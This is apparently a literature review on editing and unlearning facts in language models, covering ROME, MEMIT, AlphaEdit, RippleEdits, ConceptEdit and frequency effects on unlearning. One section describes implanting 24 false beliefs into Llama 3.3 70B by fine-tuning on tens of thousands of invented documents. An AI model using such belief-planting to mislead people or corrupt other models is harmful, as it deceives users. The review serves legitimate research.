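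Perplexingness is a rough measure of conflict. A rare word tends to have a low probability both before and after an edit, so high perplexingness would correlate with low probability after the edit even if the edit contradicted nothing. Perplexingness also depends on the number of possible answers. If a model assigns equal probability to all 365 birthdays, each has a probability of 0.27%, and any new birthday has a perplexingness of 5.9. If the model also assigns 0.27% to "plant" as the category for cats, that edit gets the same score, although it conflicts with general knowledge and the birthday edit doesn't.

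In this study, the *old* answer's probability did not correlate significantly with editing success. This seems to conflict with the evidence that known facts are harder to edit than unknown ones. But the study scored edits only on their original prompts, where the old answer's probability seems to matter least.

### General and specific concepts

General edits were more perplexing than specific ones in all three models, but they were significantly harder to make only with MEMIT in both GPT-2 models and with ROME in GPT-2 XL. For fine-tuning and LoRA in the GPT-2 models, the p-values were between 0.96 and 0.99. If the tests were one-sided, as Ge and colleagues' description suggests, general edits were if anything easier with these methods.

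Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested a related kind of edit in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, giving one concept the definition of another. For example, one edit defines a publisher as a "very tall building". The model should then stop classifying Victoria University Press as a publisher, because it's a company, not a building. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts with 8,767 instances.

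The edits in the table replaced a concept's definition with that of another concept in the same broad category, or *superclass*. The table shows how accurately the edited models predicted the words of the new definition, and the net share of instances that they no longer placed under the edited concept.

| Model and method | New definition | Instances removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% |
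| Llama 2 7B Chat, ROME | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MEMIT | 91% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 96% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 95% | 17% |

Fine-tuning did best on the definition and worst on its consequences. The poor result on consequences was not only due to the model leaving the new definition out of its text. GPT-4 judged that 366 of the definitions Llama 2 wrote after fine-tuning were closer to the new definition and only 71 were closer to the old one.

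With ROME and MEMIT, many instances may have stayed unchanged because each one, such as "Victoria University Press", is a different subject from "publisher" and has its own key.

Conflict made some difference in ConceptEdit. The models' written definitions matched the new definition more often when it came from the same superclass as the old one, although the standard editing scores barely changed. Some methods did slightly better on the most specific concepts than on those in the middle of the hierarchy, but Wang and colleagues considered the gap too small to matter.

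This finding is evidence against the idea that general concepts are inherently harder to edit. HierarchyData can't separate a concept's level from the size of the change. In its main example, the specific edit turns one animal into another, while the general edit turns an animal into a plant. ConceptEdit examined level and distance separately, and distance seems to matter more. Differences between the models may also matter, since level made no significant difference in GPT-J either, and GPT-J is closer in size to Llama 2 7B than to the GPT-2 models.

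### Implausible facts in a larger model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide better evidence about conflict. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by plausibility:

- *Events after the model's training data ends*, which nothing in that data contradicts.
- *Plausible false events*, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022. These contradict the training data but not basic knowledge of the world.
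- *Subtle technical falsehoods*, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- *Egregious falsehoods*, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The most successful method fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The researchers then checked whether the model used the fact in practical tasks and estimates, and whether it still defended the fact when challenged.

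The method worked well for most facts, including the plausible false events, but was much less reliable for the egregious ones. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. AlphaEdit did badly on all these tests. It often inserted one aspect of a false fact without a coherent set of related beliefs.

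The plausible false events usually held up, even though the model's training data contradicted them. So an edit seems to be harder when it contradicts a principle that supports many other facts than when it contradicts a particular event. But the experiment was small, with 24 facts in four groups, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as how often the training data mentions their topics.

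### Testing what an edit implies

RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built, tests consequences directly. Its facts come from Wikidata and form three subsets:

- *Recent*: 2,000 true facts that were new or had changed after July 2022, so the older models in the study were unlikely to know them.
- *Random*: 1,000 edits to false answers, with subjects drawn equally from ten levels of popularity.
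- *Popular*: 1,000 edits to false answers, with subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed.

One example gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question then test what should follow:

- *Logical generalisation* asks for facts that follow by a rule. Prince should now be Nicholas's sibling.
- *Compositionality I* asks about the new answer, for example what Prince's sibling does for a living.
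- *Compositionality II* reaches the subject indirectly, for example by asking for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records.
- *Subject aliasing* repeats the edited question with another name, such as Prince Roger Nelson.

Other questions test whether the edit changed facts that should stay the same. The scores leave out both edits that failed on their own prompt and questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit.

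Accuracy on aliases was at least 87% in every setting. It was much lower on the other tests, as these results for MEMIT in GPT-2 XL show.

| Test | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 21.8% | 58.4% | 6.7% |
| Compositionality I | 30.3% | 30.5% | 45.2% |
| Compositionality II | 46.2% | 49.8% | 21.2% |

ROME edits to GPT-J also showed the gap in logical generalisation, scoring 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder to edit because more facts depend on them. The average popular subject appears in 115 Wikidata facts, compared with 13 for a random one.

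That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since popular facts did better on Compositionality I. The subsets also contain different mixes of relations. In GPT-2 XL, about 71% of the popular questions met the conditions for scoring, compared with 33% of the random ones, so the random results come from a more heavily filtered set.

Old answers account for only some of the failures. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that the original LLaMA 7B gave after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them and avoided answering in 45%, for example by writing "unknown". In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. So in most cases, the edit changed the model's answer about the related fact without correcting it.

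The same model did much better when the new fact was in its prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On logical generalisation for popular facts, it scored 57% this way, compared with 22% when edited with ROME. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences of a new fact, but fewer when ROME had written the fact into its weights.

### Later results on the same tests

Newer editing methods still have trouble with the consequences of an edit. *SUIT* (2025) tested AlphaEdit on 100 popular edits and reports scores of 21% on logical generalisation, 48% on Compositionality I and 0% on Compositionality II. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) found that ROME's edits to Llama 2 7B succeeded 99% of the time on the edited fact, but only 20% and 4% on the two compositionality tests.

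Compositionality II may be so hard because ROME's edit takes effect only when the edited layer processes the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, and by the time the model has inferred who the founder is, processing may already be past that layer. Cao and colleagues adjusted the model's internal vectors in later layers instead of its weights, which raised the Compositionality II score from 4% to 25%. But Compositionality I fell from 20% to 7%, and success on the edit itself fell to 82%.

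*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation and 43.2% on a reasoning test that combines the two kinds of compositionality, as *ChainEdit* (2025) also does. However, Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts as additional edits, so the scores measure how well a method can insert a group of connected facts, not whether the consequences follow from a single edit.

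Even with this help, AlphaEdit got about four in ten of the logical consequences wrong. Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why connected edits can be hard to make together. Suppose two facts have keys k₁ and k₂ and need the values v₁ and v₂. The edited matrix Ŵ has to map each key to its value, so it must also map the difference between the keys to the difference between the values. This requires

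size of Ŵ ≥ ‖v₁ − v₂‖ / ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

where the size of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values are 2 apart, the matrix has to stretch that difference 20 times. Malmö's country and currency both have Malmö as their subject, so their keys may be almost identical. An editor then has to find values that are also close together but still produce both new answers.

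Huang and colleagues' method plans the values jointly to reduce this problem. It scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 58.2% on reasoning, but success on the edit itself fell from 99.2% to 96.2%.

Some apparent successes require no reasoning because the model can copy the answer from the edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that the answer appears word for word in the edit for 32% of their RippleEdits test questions. Further training on the new fact raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on questions about consequences from 12% to 76% when it could copy the answer. On the other questions, accuracy fell from 9% to 8%.

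One method trains a second network to adjust each edit so that the model also answers questions about the edit's consequences. Accuracy on questions that couldn't be answered by copying rose to 22%, the same as when the new fact was placed in the prompt. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing background knowledge, since a model can't name the prime minister's sibling if it never learned who the siblings were. On a new dataset about well-known entities, the method scored 64% on the kinds of entities and relations it had trained on, but 18% on the hardest test, which used unfamiliar ones.

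Supplying the new fact in the prompt remains a strong alternative to editing the weights. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), a system that retrieves the new fact when needed scored 44% overall on RippleEdits with Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 17% for AlphaEdit and 15% for ROME.

Small differences between these studies mean little. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that excluding failed edits means scoring each method on a different subset, which ranged from 18 to 99 of 100 edits in that study. Such choices can change scores substantially. For MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, Cohen and colleagues reported 21% on Compositionality II for popular facts, while Cao and colleagues reported 0% on their own selection of 120 popular edits.

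### When nobody knows what should follow

All these scores depend on each edit having a known set of correct consequences, but Hase and colleagues argue that many edits don't have one. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were from the same country, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or the history of the solar system might have been completely different.

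Ordinary edits have the same problem. If Malmö had always been Danish, its residents would probably speak Danish, but if Denmark had annexed it last week, they would still speak Swedish. The edit "Malmö is in Denmark" fits both histories, so neither language is clearly wrong.

The RippleEdits paper contains a similar ambiguity. In one example, giving Prince a new sibling should leave his mother unchanged. Elsewhere, the paper describes a rule that the mother of a person's sibling is also that person's mother, which would change Prince's mother. Either result could be right, depending on whether the two are half-siblings and whose family the edit changes.

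This makes low scores harder to interpret. If the expected answer is debatable for a fifth of the questions, even an ideal editing method could score as low as 80%. RippleEdits also counts "unknown" as a failure, although it may be a reasonable answer when the edit leaves the matter open. These problems probably lower scores most for structured facts, because they have more consequences to disagree about. Part of the gap between random and popular facts could therefore come from the test itself.

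One way to limit ambiguity is to choose edits whose consequences people agree on. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) moves familiar things into new categories and then tests their properties with multiple-choice questions. If a cobra becomes a dog, for example, it should bark. For properties that should change, people chose the expected answer 86% of the time. Llama 2 7B scored 43% after ROME, 47% with the new fact in the prompt, and 23% after fine-tuning, which is about chance. Since people mostly agreed on the answers, ambiguity can't explain most of the gap between them and the model.

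For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues instead wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. For example, the description could specify whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year. This removes some of the ambiguity, but it also gives the model consequences that it would have to infer from a shorter edit.

Hase and colleagues calculated the right answers in their artificial world, where a person's education affects the likely occupation. If *u* stands for a possible place of education, the probability of an occupation is

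P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | u) · P(u).

Hase and colleagues trained a small model on text about a world where a person's education affects their likely occupation, then edited the model by fine-tuning. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended an architecture school, 91% of whose graduates become architects. If 10% of people who studied elsewhere become architects, the probability that this person is an architect should now be 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 87%. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question like this one, the model output the new education 100% of the time and the correct dependent answer 1% of the time.

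Even this standard involves a choice, because the formula ignores any direct evidence about the person's own occupation. If the training text repeatedly describes someone as a film producer, learning that she attended a different university is a weak reason to doubt it. The formula fits better if the edit means "imagine she had studied somewhere else". The 1% result shows that the model didn't make the inference the test expects, which a sensible reader might not always make either.

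### One answer or all of them

How easy it is to change a fact can therefore depend on what counts as success. In ConceptEdit and TAXI, fine-tuning was better than ROME at changing the target answer but worse at changing what followed from it. Similarly, one fact can be easier to edit than another by the first measure and harder by the second.

A structured fact can be easier to change than an arbitrary one, but harder to change along with all its consequences. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 5% chance that Malmö is in Denmark. That is a perplexingness of 3.0, compared with 5.9 for a stranger's new birthday, so the city should be slightly easier to edit. Suppose the edit succeeds 99% of the time for the city and 95% for the birthday. The city has five consequences to get right, while the birthday has only the star sign. If each consequence independently comes out right 60%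 of the time, the model gets everything right in about 8% of the city edits and 57% of the birthday edits. None of these experiments compared arbitrary and structured facts in this way.

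## Is frequently seen knowledge harder to unlearn?

Knowledge that a model saw often in training seems harder to unlearn, although the best evidence comes from small or fairly old models. The difference is easy to miss because frequent and rare facts can look equally forgotten when the test resembles the unlearning data. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since facts that a model saw equally often still differ widely in how hard they are to unlearn.

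### Invented people, some seen ten times as often

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested the effect of frequency most directly. They expected repetition to strengthen a model's belief in a fact and so make the fact harder to remove. Their first experiment used 10,000 invented biographies with the same six attributes as those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The team then produced a question about each attribute and split the people into four groups:

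- *Retain*, half the people. The models trained on both their biographies and their questions.
- *Frequent*, a sixth. The models trained only on their biographies, repeated ten times as often as the others.
- *Rare*, a sixth. The models trained only on their biographies, without the extra repetition.
- *Utility*, a sixth. These people were like the rare group, but the team never unlearned them, so any loss here is a side effect.

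The team trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20 million to 210 million parameters. The models learned to complete the biographies almost perfectly. They also correctly answered about 80% of questions about people whose questions they had not seen in training. By the end of training, these scores were similar for the frequent and rare groups.

Krishnan and colleagues used only the questions to unlearn an attribute. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on questions about employers cut accuracy on those questions to below 20% for both groups. But when the model completed biographies, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent group. The pattern was similar for other attributes and in the larger models.

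The same result appeared with SimNPO, but this adds less independent support than it might seem to, because SimNPO stays close to plain gradient ascent at the team's setting of β = 0.1. For a one-token answer, the factor that multiplies the gradient-ascent step falls only from 0.99 to 0.89 as the answer's probability drops from 90% to 10%.

Refusal training was the exception. After the models learned to answer "I don't know", their accuracy on biographies stayed at or above 98% for both groups. The models had never seen that phrase before, and the team thinks they probably just memorised it as a response. If the unlearning removed almost nothing from either group, frequency could not have made a difference.

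This experiment isolates frequency unusually well, because the frequently and rarely seen people had the same kinds of facts, drawn from the same lists, with the same number of connections. However, the program reworded the repeated biographies, so the models saw the frequent facts in more wordings as well as more often. The team unlearned only arbitrary facts, leaving out the one predictable attribute, the employer's city, which the models had learned less well. The result therefore can't show whether repetition protects structured facts in the same way.

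Larger models kept more of the biographies even as they stopped answering the questions. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure gets harder as models grow. However, they unlearned the two larger models with a lower learning rate (0.00008 instead of 0.0002) and slightly more weight on the retain set. Those settings could account for part of the widening gap.

### Real facts, counted in the training data

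The second experiment used OLMo 7B, a 2024 model with public training data. The team used three datasets of facts: countries' capitals, books' authors, and zsRE, which mixes many relations. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training data. They divided each dataset into three groups by count, then had the model unlearn up to 100 facts from either the rarest or the most frequent group. They used the middle group as the retain set.

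| Dataset | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| zsRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

For a similar loss of general ability, the model kept more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones.

Comparing Beijing with Oranjestad, the capital of Aruba, keeps the relation and the type of answer the same. Most studies of popularity and editing don't do this, so their results could reflect differences between relations. But China is also more famous than Aruba and has many more links to other facts. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem by using invented people, so it makes it more likely that frequency itself matters for real facts too.

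### Producing an answer and recognising one

Krishnan and colleagues tested OLMo in two ways. In the first, the model answered a reworded version of each question. In the second, they gave it ten worked examples followed by a question with its answer, such as "What is the capital of China?" and "Beijing", and compared the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False".

The two tests often gave different results for frequent facts. Even when the model stopped producing the answers, it still scored 99% or higher on the true-or-false test. Scores for rare facts fell further on both tests.

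The disagreement makes sense given what the unlearning targeted. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "Beijing" after a question about China's capital, but it doesn't directly change the probability of "True" after a prompt that already contains "Beijing". Guessing also gives the right answer to a true-or-false question half the time.

The true-or-false test apparently used only correct pairs from the forget set, so a model that always answered "True" would score 100%. Adding false pairs, such as China and Shanghai, would reveal this. A general preference for "True" can't easily explain why rare facts did worse, although the team unlearned the two groups in separate copies of the model, which could differ in that preference.

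Rare facts may also be easier to block, even if they are no easier to remove. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from unpopular ones, but that its recall differed far more between the two. If a model can barely recall a rare fact, a small disturbance could stop it from producing the answer. This could explain some of the gap in the first test, but less of the gap in the second.

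### Does the relation matter?

The three datasets can be compared only roughly. The table lists which tests showed better forgetting of rare facts, based on Krishnan and colleagues' descriptions of each experiment.

| Dataset | Gradient ascent | SimNPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Both tests | Both tests | Both tests |
| zsRE | Both tests | Both tests | Both tests |
| Book authors | Produced answers only | No difference noted | True-or-false only |

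Frequency made a less consistent difference for book authors. This could be because frequency matters less when the answer set is open-ended, but a simpler explanation is that the frequency gap was smallest for books and the counts were probably least accurate. For example, the rare group includes "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. Few people write out the full title, so the count misses the many passages the model must have seen about Shakespeare's *Othello*.

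Gottesman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also labelling indirect mentions, which a count of exact names misses. They found that frequency didn't fully explain which facts a model learned and forgot during training, and they also examined how often the text named both entities explicitly.

zsRE has the opposite problem, because frequency may be mixed up with relation type. Three of the six most frequent examples that the team lists ask for a country's continent, which has only a few possible answers. The rare examples include the publishers of video games and the material of a statue. The consistent results for zsRE therefore can't show that frequency has the same effect in every relation.

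Absolute frequency is also hard to compare across the datasets. The median rare capital has about 40 times as many co-occurrences as the median rare book, and nearly as many as a book in the middle group. If only the count mattered, rare capitals would be about as hard to unlearn as moderately well-known books. The experiment can't test this because the team tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each dataset.

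### Strong initial confidence

Repetition could protect a fact by making the model more confident in it. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter for gradient ascent. Let *p* be the answer's probability, and suppose each small step lowers only the answer's own score, by an amount proportional to 1 − p. In terms of the odds o = p/(1 − p), each step lowers ln *o* by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + o). Adding up the steps from o₀ to o₁ gives a total proportional to

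(o₀ − o₁) + ln(o₀/o₁).

| Starting probability | Relative number of steps to reach 10% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13 |
| 99% | 106 |
| 99.9% | 1,008 |

Raising the starting probability from 90% to 99% therefore makes unlearning take eight times as long. In a real model, facts share weights, so steps aimed at one fact also affect others, and the difference in unlearning time should be smaller.

*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) provides some evidence that confident answers are hard to unlearn. It studies a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Before unlearning, 92% of the 7,211 token positions tested had a correct-token probability above 90%. After three passes through the data with one version of the unlearning loss, 56% still did. Reversing only the direction in which the loss compared two probability distributions reduced this to 11%.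 So the difficulty of unlearning confident answers depends partly on the loss, and a better loss might remove much of it.

*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) predicts the opposite. Its theory, which is about classifiers, also starts from the fact that low-confidence examples have larger gradients. But it treats a large gradient as a sign of strong memorisation, and concludes that ordinary unlearning removes too little of the low-confidence examples and too much of the confident ones. That seems hard to reconcile with gradient ascent on language models, where a larger gradient also makes the unlearning update larger.

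Confidence explains the biography results less directly, because accuracy on the unlearned questions fell for both groups. The groups differed in how much the loss spread to biographies, which the team hadn't trained against. Training on the questions affects biographies only indirectly and more weakly, so a strong answer could persist there even after the model stops giving it to the questions. Similarly, edits to popular facts usually work on the original prompt but fail more often on rewordings.

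### More routes to the answer

Another possibility is that a frequently repeated fact gives the model more ways to reach the answer, and unlearning blocks only some of them. A model can still reach an answer in one form of language after losing it in another. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned facts in English and then passed the same test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi's own script.

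But having seen a fact in more wordings doesn't seem to make unlearning harder. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts, using either one description or three paraphrases of each. They then measured how fast the targeted facts disappeared relative to those meant to be kept. Unlearning worked at least as well with paraphrases in about nine out of ten of the 48 comparisons, so varied wording probably doesn't explain why the frequent biographies were harder to unlearn. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the facts to be kept also had paraphrases, which may have protected them.

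Mixing facts together mattered more. When a paragraph interwove facts to forget with facts to keep, unlearning often removed both at about the same rate. Writing each fact as its own sentence within the paragraph made unlearning more selective in every comparison. A well-known fact probably appears alongside many others, which could make it harder to remove without losing them too. Mixing can't explain the result for the invented people, because every biography gave each fact its own sentence.

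Maharjan and Liu (2026) test this indirectly on real entities in *ShadowBench*. They used page views, references and article length to identify popular and obscure entities in technology, tennis and acting. After making Qwen3 8B unlearn an entity, they described the entity without naming it and asked the model to pick another fact about it from several options. The model named the unlearned entity in its written reasoning more than 74% of the time for popular entities, and never for obscure ones.

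This fits the idea that popular entities leave more routes open, but the accuracy results don't. The model still chose the correct fact 60% to 90% of the time for obscure entities, and in two of the three areas it did better on the obscure entity than on the popular one. Each result seems to come from a single entity, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Maharjan and Liu also measured popularity instead of counting how often each entity appears in the training data. Their results leave the effect of frequency in newer models uncertain, but they give little reason to reject it.

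### Too little unlearning?

Frequent facts might simply need more unlearning steps. A study that gives every fact the same number of steps would then find frequent facts harder to remove, even if a longer run would remove them just as well. Krishnan and colleagues partly address this by comparing groups at a similar loss of general ability. Extra steps can add to that loss, so a fact that needs more of them is harder to remove in practice, even if the model eventually forgets it.

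*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) contains an anecdote that fits this idea. Its method makes a model revise an answer until it no longer reveals the fact. Gemma 27B needed 21 rounds for the publication date of Harry Potter but only two or three for questions the paper calls less popular. However, one of those questions asked for J. K. Rowling's first novel, which is also well known.

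The amount of unlearning can also change which method looks best. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, a form of gradient ascent that tries to keep other outputs unchanged. At 0.00005, KL Min did much better than RMU. A gap between frequent and rare facts at a single setting could be just as misleading, so it helps that the gap appeared with several methods and datasets.

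Chew and colleagues also compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning. With identical settings, the invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. The models had probably seen the real faces and landmarks more often, but they had also learned them earlier and connected them to more knowledge. This is a reason to be careful with results about invented, fine-tuned facts, including most results from TOFU, a widely used set of questions about 200 fictional authors.

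### Facts seen equally often

TOFU has 20 questions about each fictional author, and fine-tuning normally shows the model every question equally often. If some answers are still much harder to unlearn than others, the difference can't be due to frequency.

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found large differences of this kind. They looked at each fact's *circuit*, the set of connections between parts of the model that matter most for its answer. First, they ran trial unlearning to find facts that were consistently easy or hard to remove, and extracted typical circuits for both kinds from the original model. They then scored every other fact by how closely its circuit resembled each of these:

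difficulty = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)).

Here s_E is a fact's similarity to the easy circuit and s_H is its similarity to the hard one. A fact with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6 has a difficulty of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn.

The team used these scores to choose new forget sets and tested four unlearning methods on them. Average effectiveness, measured by how little the model's output overlapped with the correct answers, was 57.8 on the usual forget set. It was 3.3 points higher on the easy set and 14.1 points lower on the hard one. Unlearning the hard set also damaged other knowledge more.

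The easy facts relied mostly on connections between early and middle MLPs, and many of these facts used the same few connections. The hard facts relied more on late layers and on connections that feed directly into the output, with less overlap between facts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning has to change more of the model to remove a scattered circuit. This resembles the idea that some facts have more routes to the answer, but here repetition during fine-tuning can't explain the extra routes.

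The scores aren't fully independent of unlearning, because the reference circuits come from trial unlearning runs, so it's unsurprising that facts with circuits like those of the hard examples were also hard. The scores stayed fairly similar when the team used a different unlearning loss in the trial runs, with a correlation of 0.76. But they correlated at only −0.27 with an existing measure of difficulty, which is based on how much a fact's probability changes when the weights are slightly disturbed. Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to tell which facts are hard to unlearn.

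The choice of questions may explain some of the differences. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that errors clustered on the same few scientific papers regardless of which algorithm was used to unlearn their claims, and suggests that question design is partly the cause.

Predictability may also affect how hard knowledge is to unlearn. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues that a model can unlearn individually memorised examples more easily than examples that share a pattern, because the shared pattern makes the model's solution more stable. That would make arbitrary facts easier to unlearn than structured ones. The theory doesn't contradict the frequency results, because "memorised" here means learned without a general rule rather than seen many times. But the paper's test of how memorisation relates to forgetting used only 50 training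 examples, and nobody has shown that the theory holds for facts in a large language model.

### Names and attributes

The kind of answer seems to matter too. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) tried to remove everything a model knew about each of 30 real people. They tested whether the model could still name each person from a description, and whether it could still give attributes such as occupation or birthplace. They used only questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, so both scores started at 100%.

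| Model and method | Names still correct | Attributes still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction in the prompt | 23% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B, NPO on Wikipedia text | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, training against attributes | 80% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction in the prompt | 34% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO on Wikipedia text | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training against attributes | 55% | 38% |

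SimNPO developed from NPO. Attributes survived better than names with both NPO and a simple instruction to forget the person. Yamashita and colleagues suggest this is because a person has one name but attributes spread over many relations, so unlearning is likely to miss some attributes.

The results of training against attributes support this explanation. The model listed facts about the person, and the team trained it to stop producing the attributes in those facts. Attributes then disappeared faster than names, so they can't be harder to forget under every method. A Wikipedia article probably repeats its subject's name far more often than the birthplace, so ordinary unlearning would train the model much more strongly against producing the name.

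The second proposed explanation is that common nouns, such as "actor", are harder to unlearn than proper nouns. After a single step of gradient ascent, the loss on proper nouns rose more than twice as much as the loss on common nouns in both models. The differences were statistically significant, but one step is very little unlearning. Common nouns also appear more often in text, and a model may be more confident about them from the start, so frequency or confidence could explain the result instead of word type.

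Guessing could also make attributes look harder to forget. Many occupations and nationalities are common, and a person's name often gives a clue to nationality or native language. A model that had forgotten everything about someone could still guess some of these attributes correctly, but it would almost never guess the person's name. Choosing only questions that the model originally answered correctly doesn't solve this, because some of those answers may have been guesses too. Measuring how much knowledge survived would require comparing the unlearned model with a model that had never learned about the person.

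## Which other facts are damaged when knowledge is changed or removed?

Changing or removing knowledge mostly damages other facts that the model processes in a similar way, such as facts about the same subject, about similar subjects or in similar words. Whether rare or popular facts are damaged more seems to depend on the method. Removing weights that few inputs use does the most harm to rare kinds of fact, while training a model on a false answer does the most harm to facts with popular answers. *Collateral damage* includes only facts that a model answered correctly before the change and gets wrong afterwards, not facts that should change along with an edit.

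### Curved and flat directions

One way to find out what a model's weights do is to nudge them and see what gets worse. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. After training, a small nudge of size ε in some direction raises the loss by about

½ · c · ε²,

where *c* is the *curvature* in that direction. If *c* is large, even a small nudge hurts. If *c* is close to zero, the direction is flat and the weights can move along it almost freely.

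Earlier research had linked memorised items to sharp curvature in the loss, because reciting something exactly depends on precise weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, pointed out that the directions these items use look flat when curvature is averaged over many items. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts. If all of them use one direction in weight space, each with a curvature of 1, the average curvature is 1. If only one fact uses another direction, with a curvature of 100, the average there is 0.1. The second direction looks ten times flatter than the first, although the one fact that uses it is extremely sensitive to changes along it.

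Merullo and colleagues used this to remove memorised text without listing what to remove. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model OLMo 2 7B and recorded what entered certain MLP matrices in three late layers, along with the gradients that came back. From these records they estimated the curvature and rewrote each matrix *W* as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ.

The vectors vⱼ are common patterns in the inputs, the vectors uᵢ are common patterns in the gradients, and Cᵢⱼ is how strongly *W* connects the two. The team kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They used examples of memorised text to choose the layers.

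The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different tasks.

| Task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model did worse on facts because it lost access to stored knowledge, not because it became worse at answering questions in general. On the quiz TriviaQA, it kept 83% of its score when answering from memory and 95% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

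The curvature method caused a loss of facts partly because it doesn't target specific passages. Merullo and colleagues also tried Balanced Subnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off so that a model forgets a given list of passages. The model kept 98% of its TriviaQA score, but it could still recite 60% of a set of famous quotations that weren't on the list, compared with 16% after the curvature method.

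### Which relations lost most

Merullo and colleagues compared 26 factual relations. Accuracy barely changed for a country's largest city or a singer's band, but it fell by 78% for a company's CEO. They see this as a sign that frequent facts survive better.

That reading needs care because the paper orders the relations by a proxy for frequency, which is how readily an older model with different training data had formed a linear formula for each relation. The order is "not *exactly* frequency", according to a footnote. Linear structure and frequency tend to occur together, so the comparison can't show which of them protected a relation. A small absolute drop also looks large in relative terms when the model knew little to begin with, since going from 9% to 2% is a 78% fall too.

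Arbitrariness can't be the whole explanation. Nobody can work out from general knowledge which band a singer belongs to or who runs a company, yet the band relation survived and the company one mostly didn't. The number of possible answers doesn't obviously explain the difference either, since there are thousands of bands.

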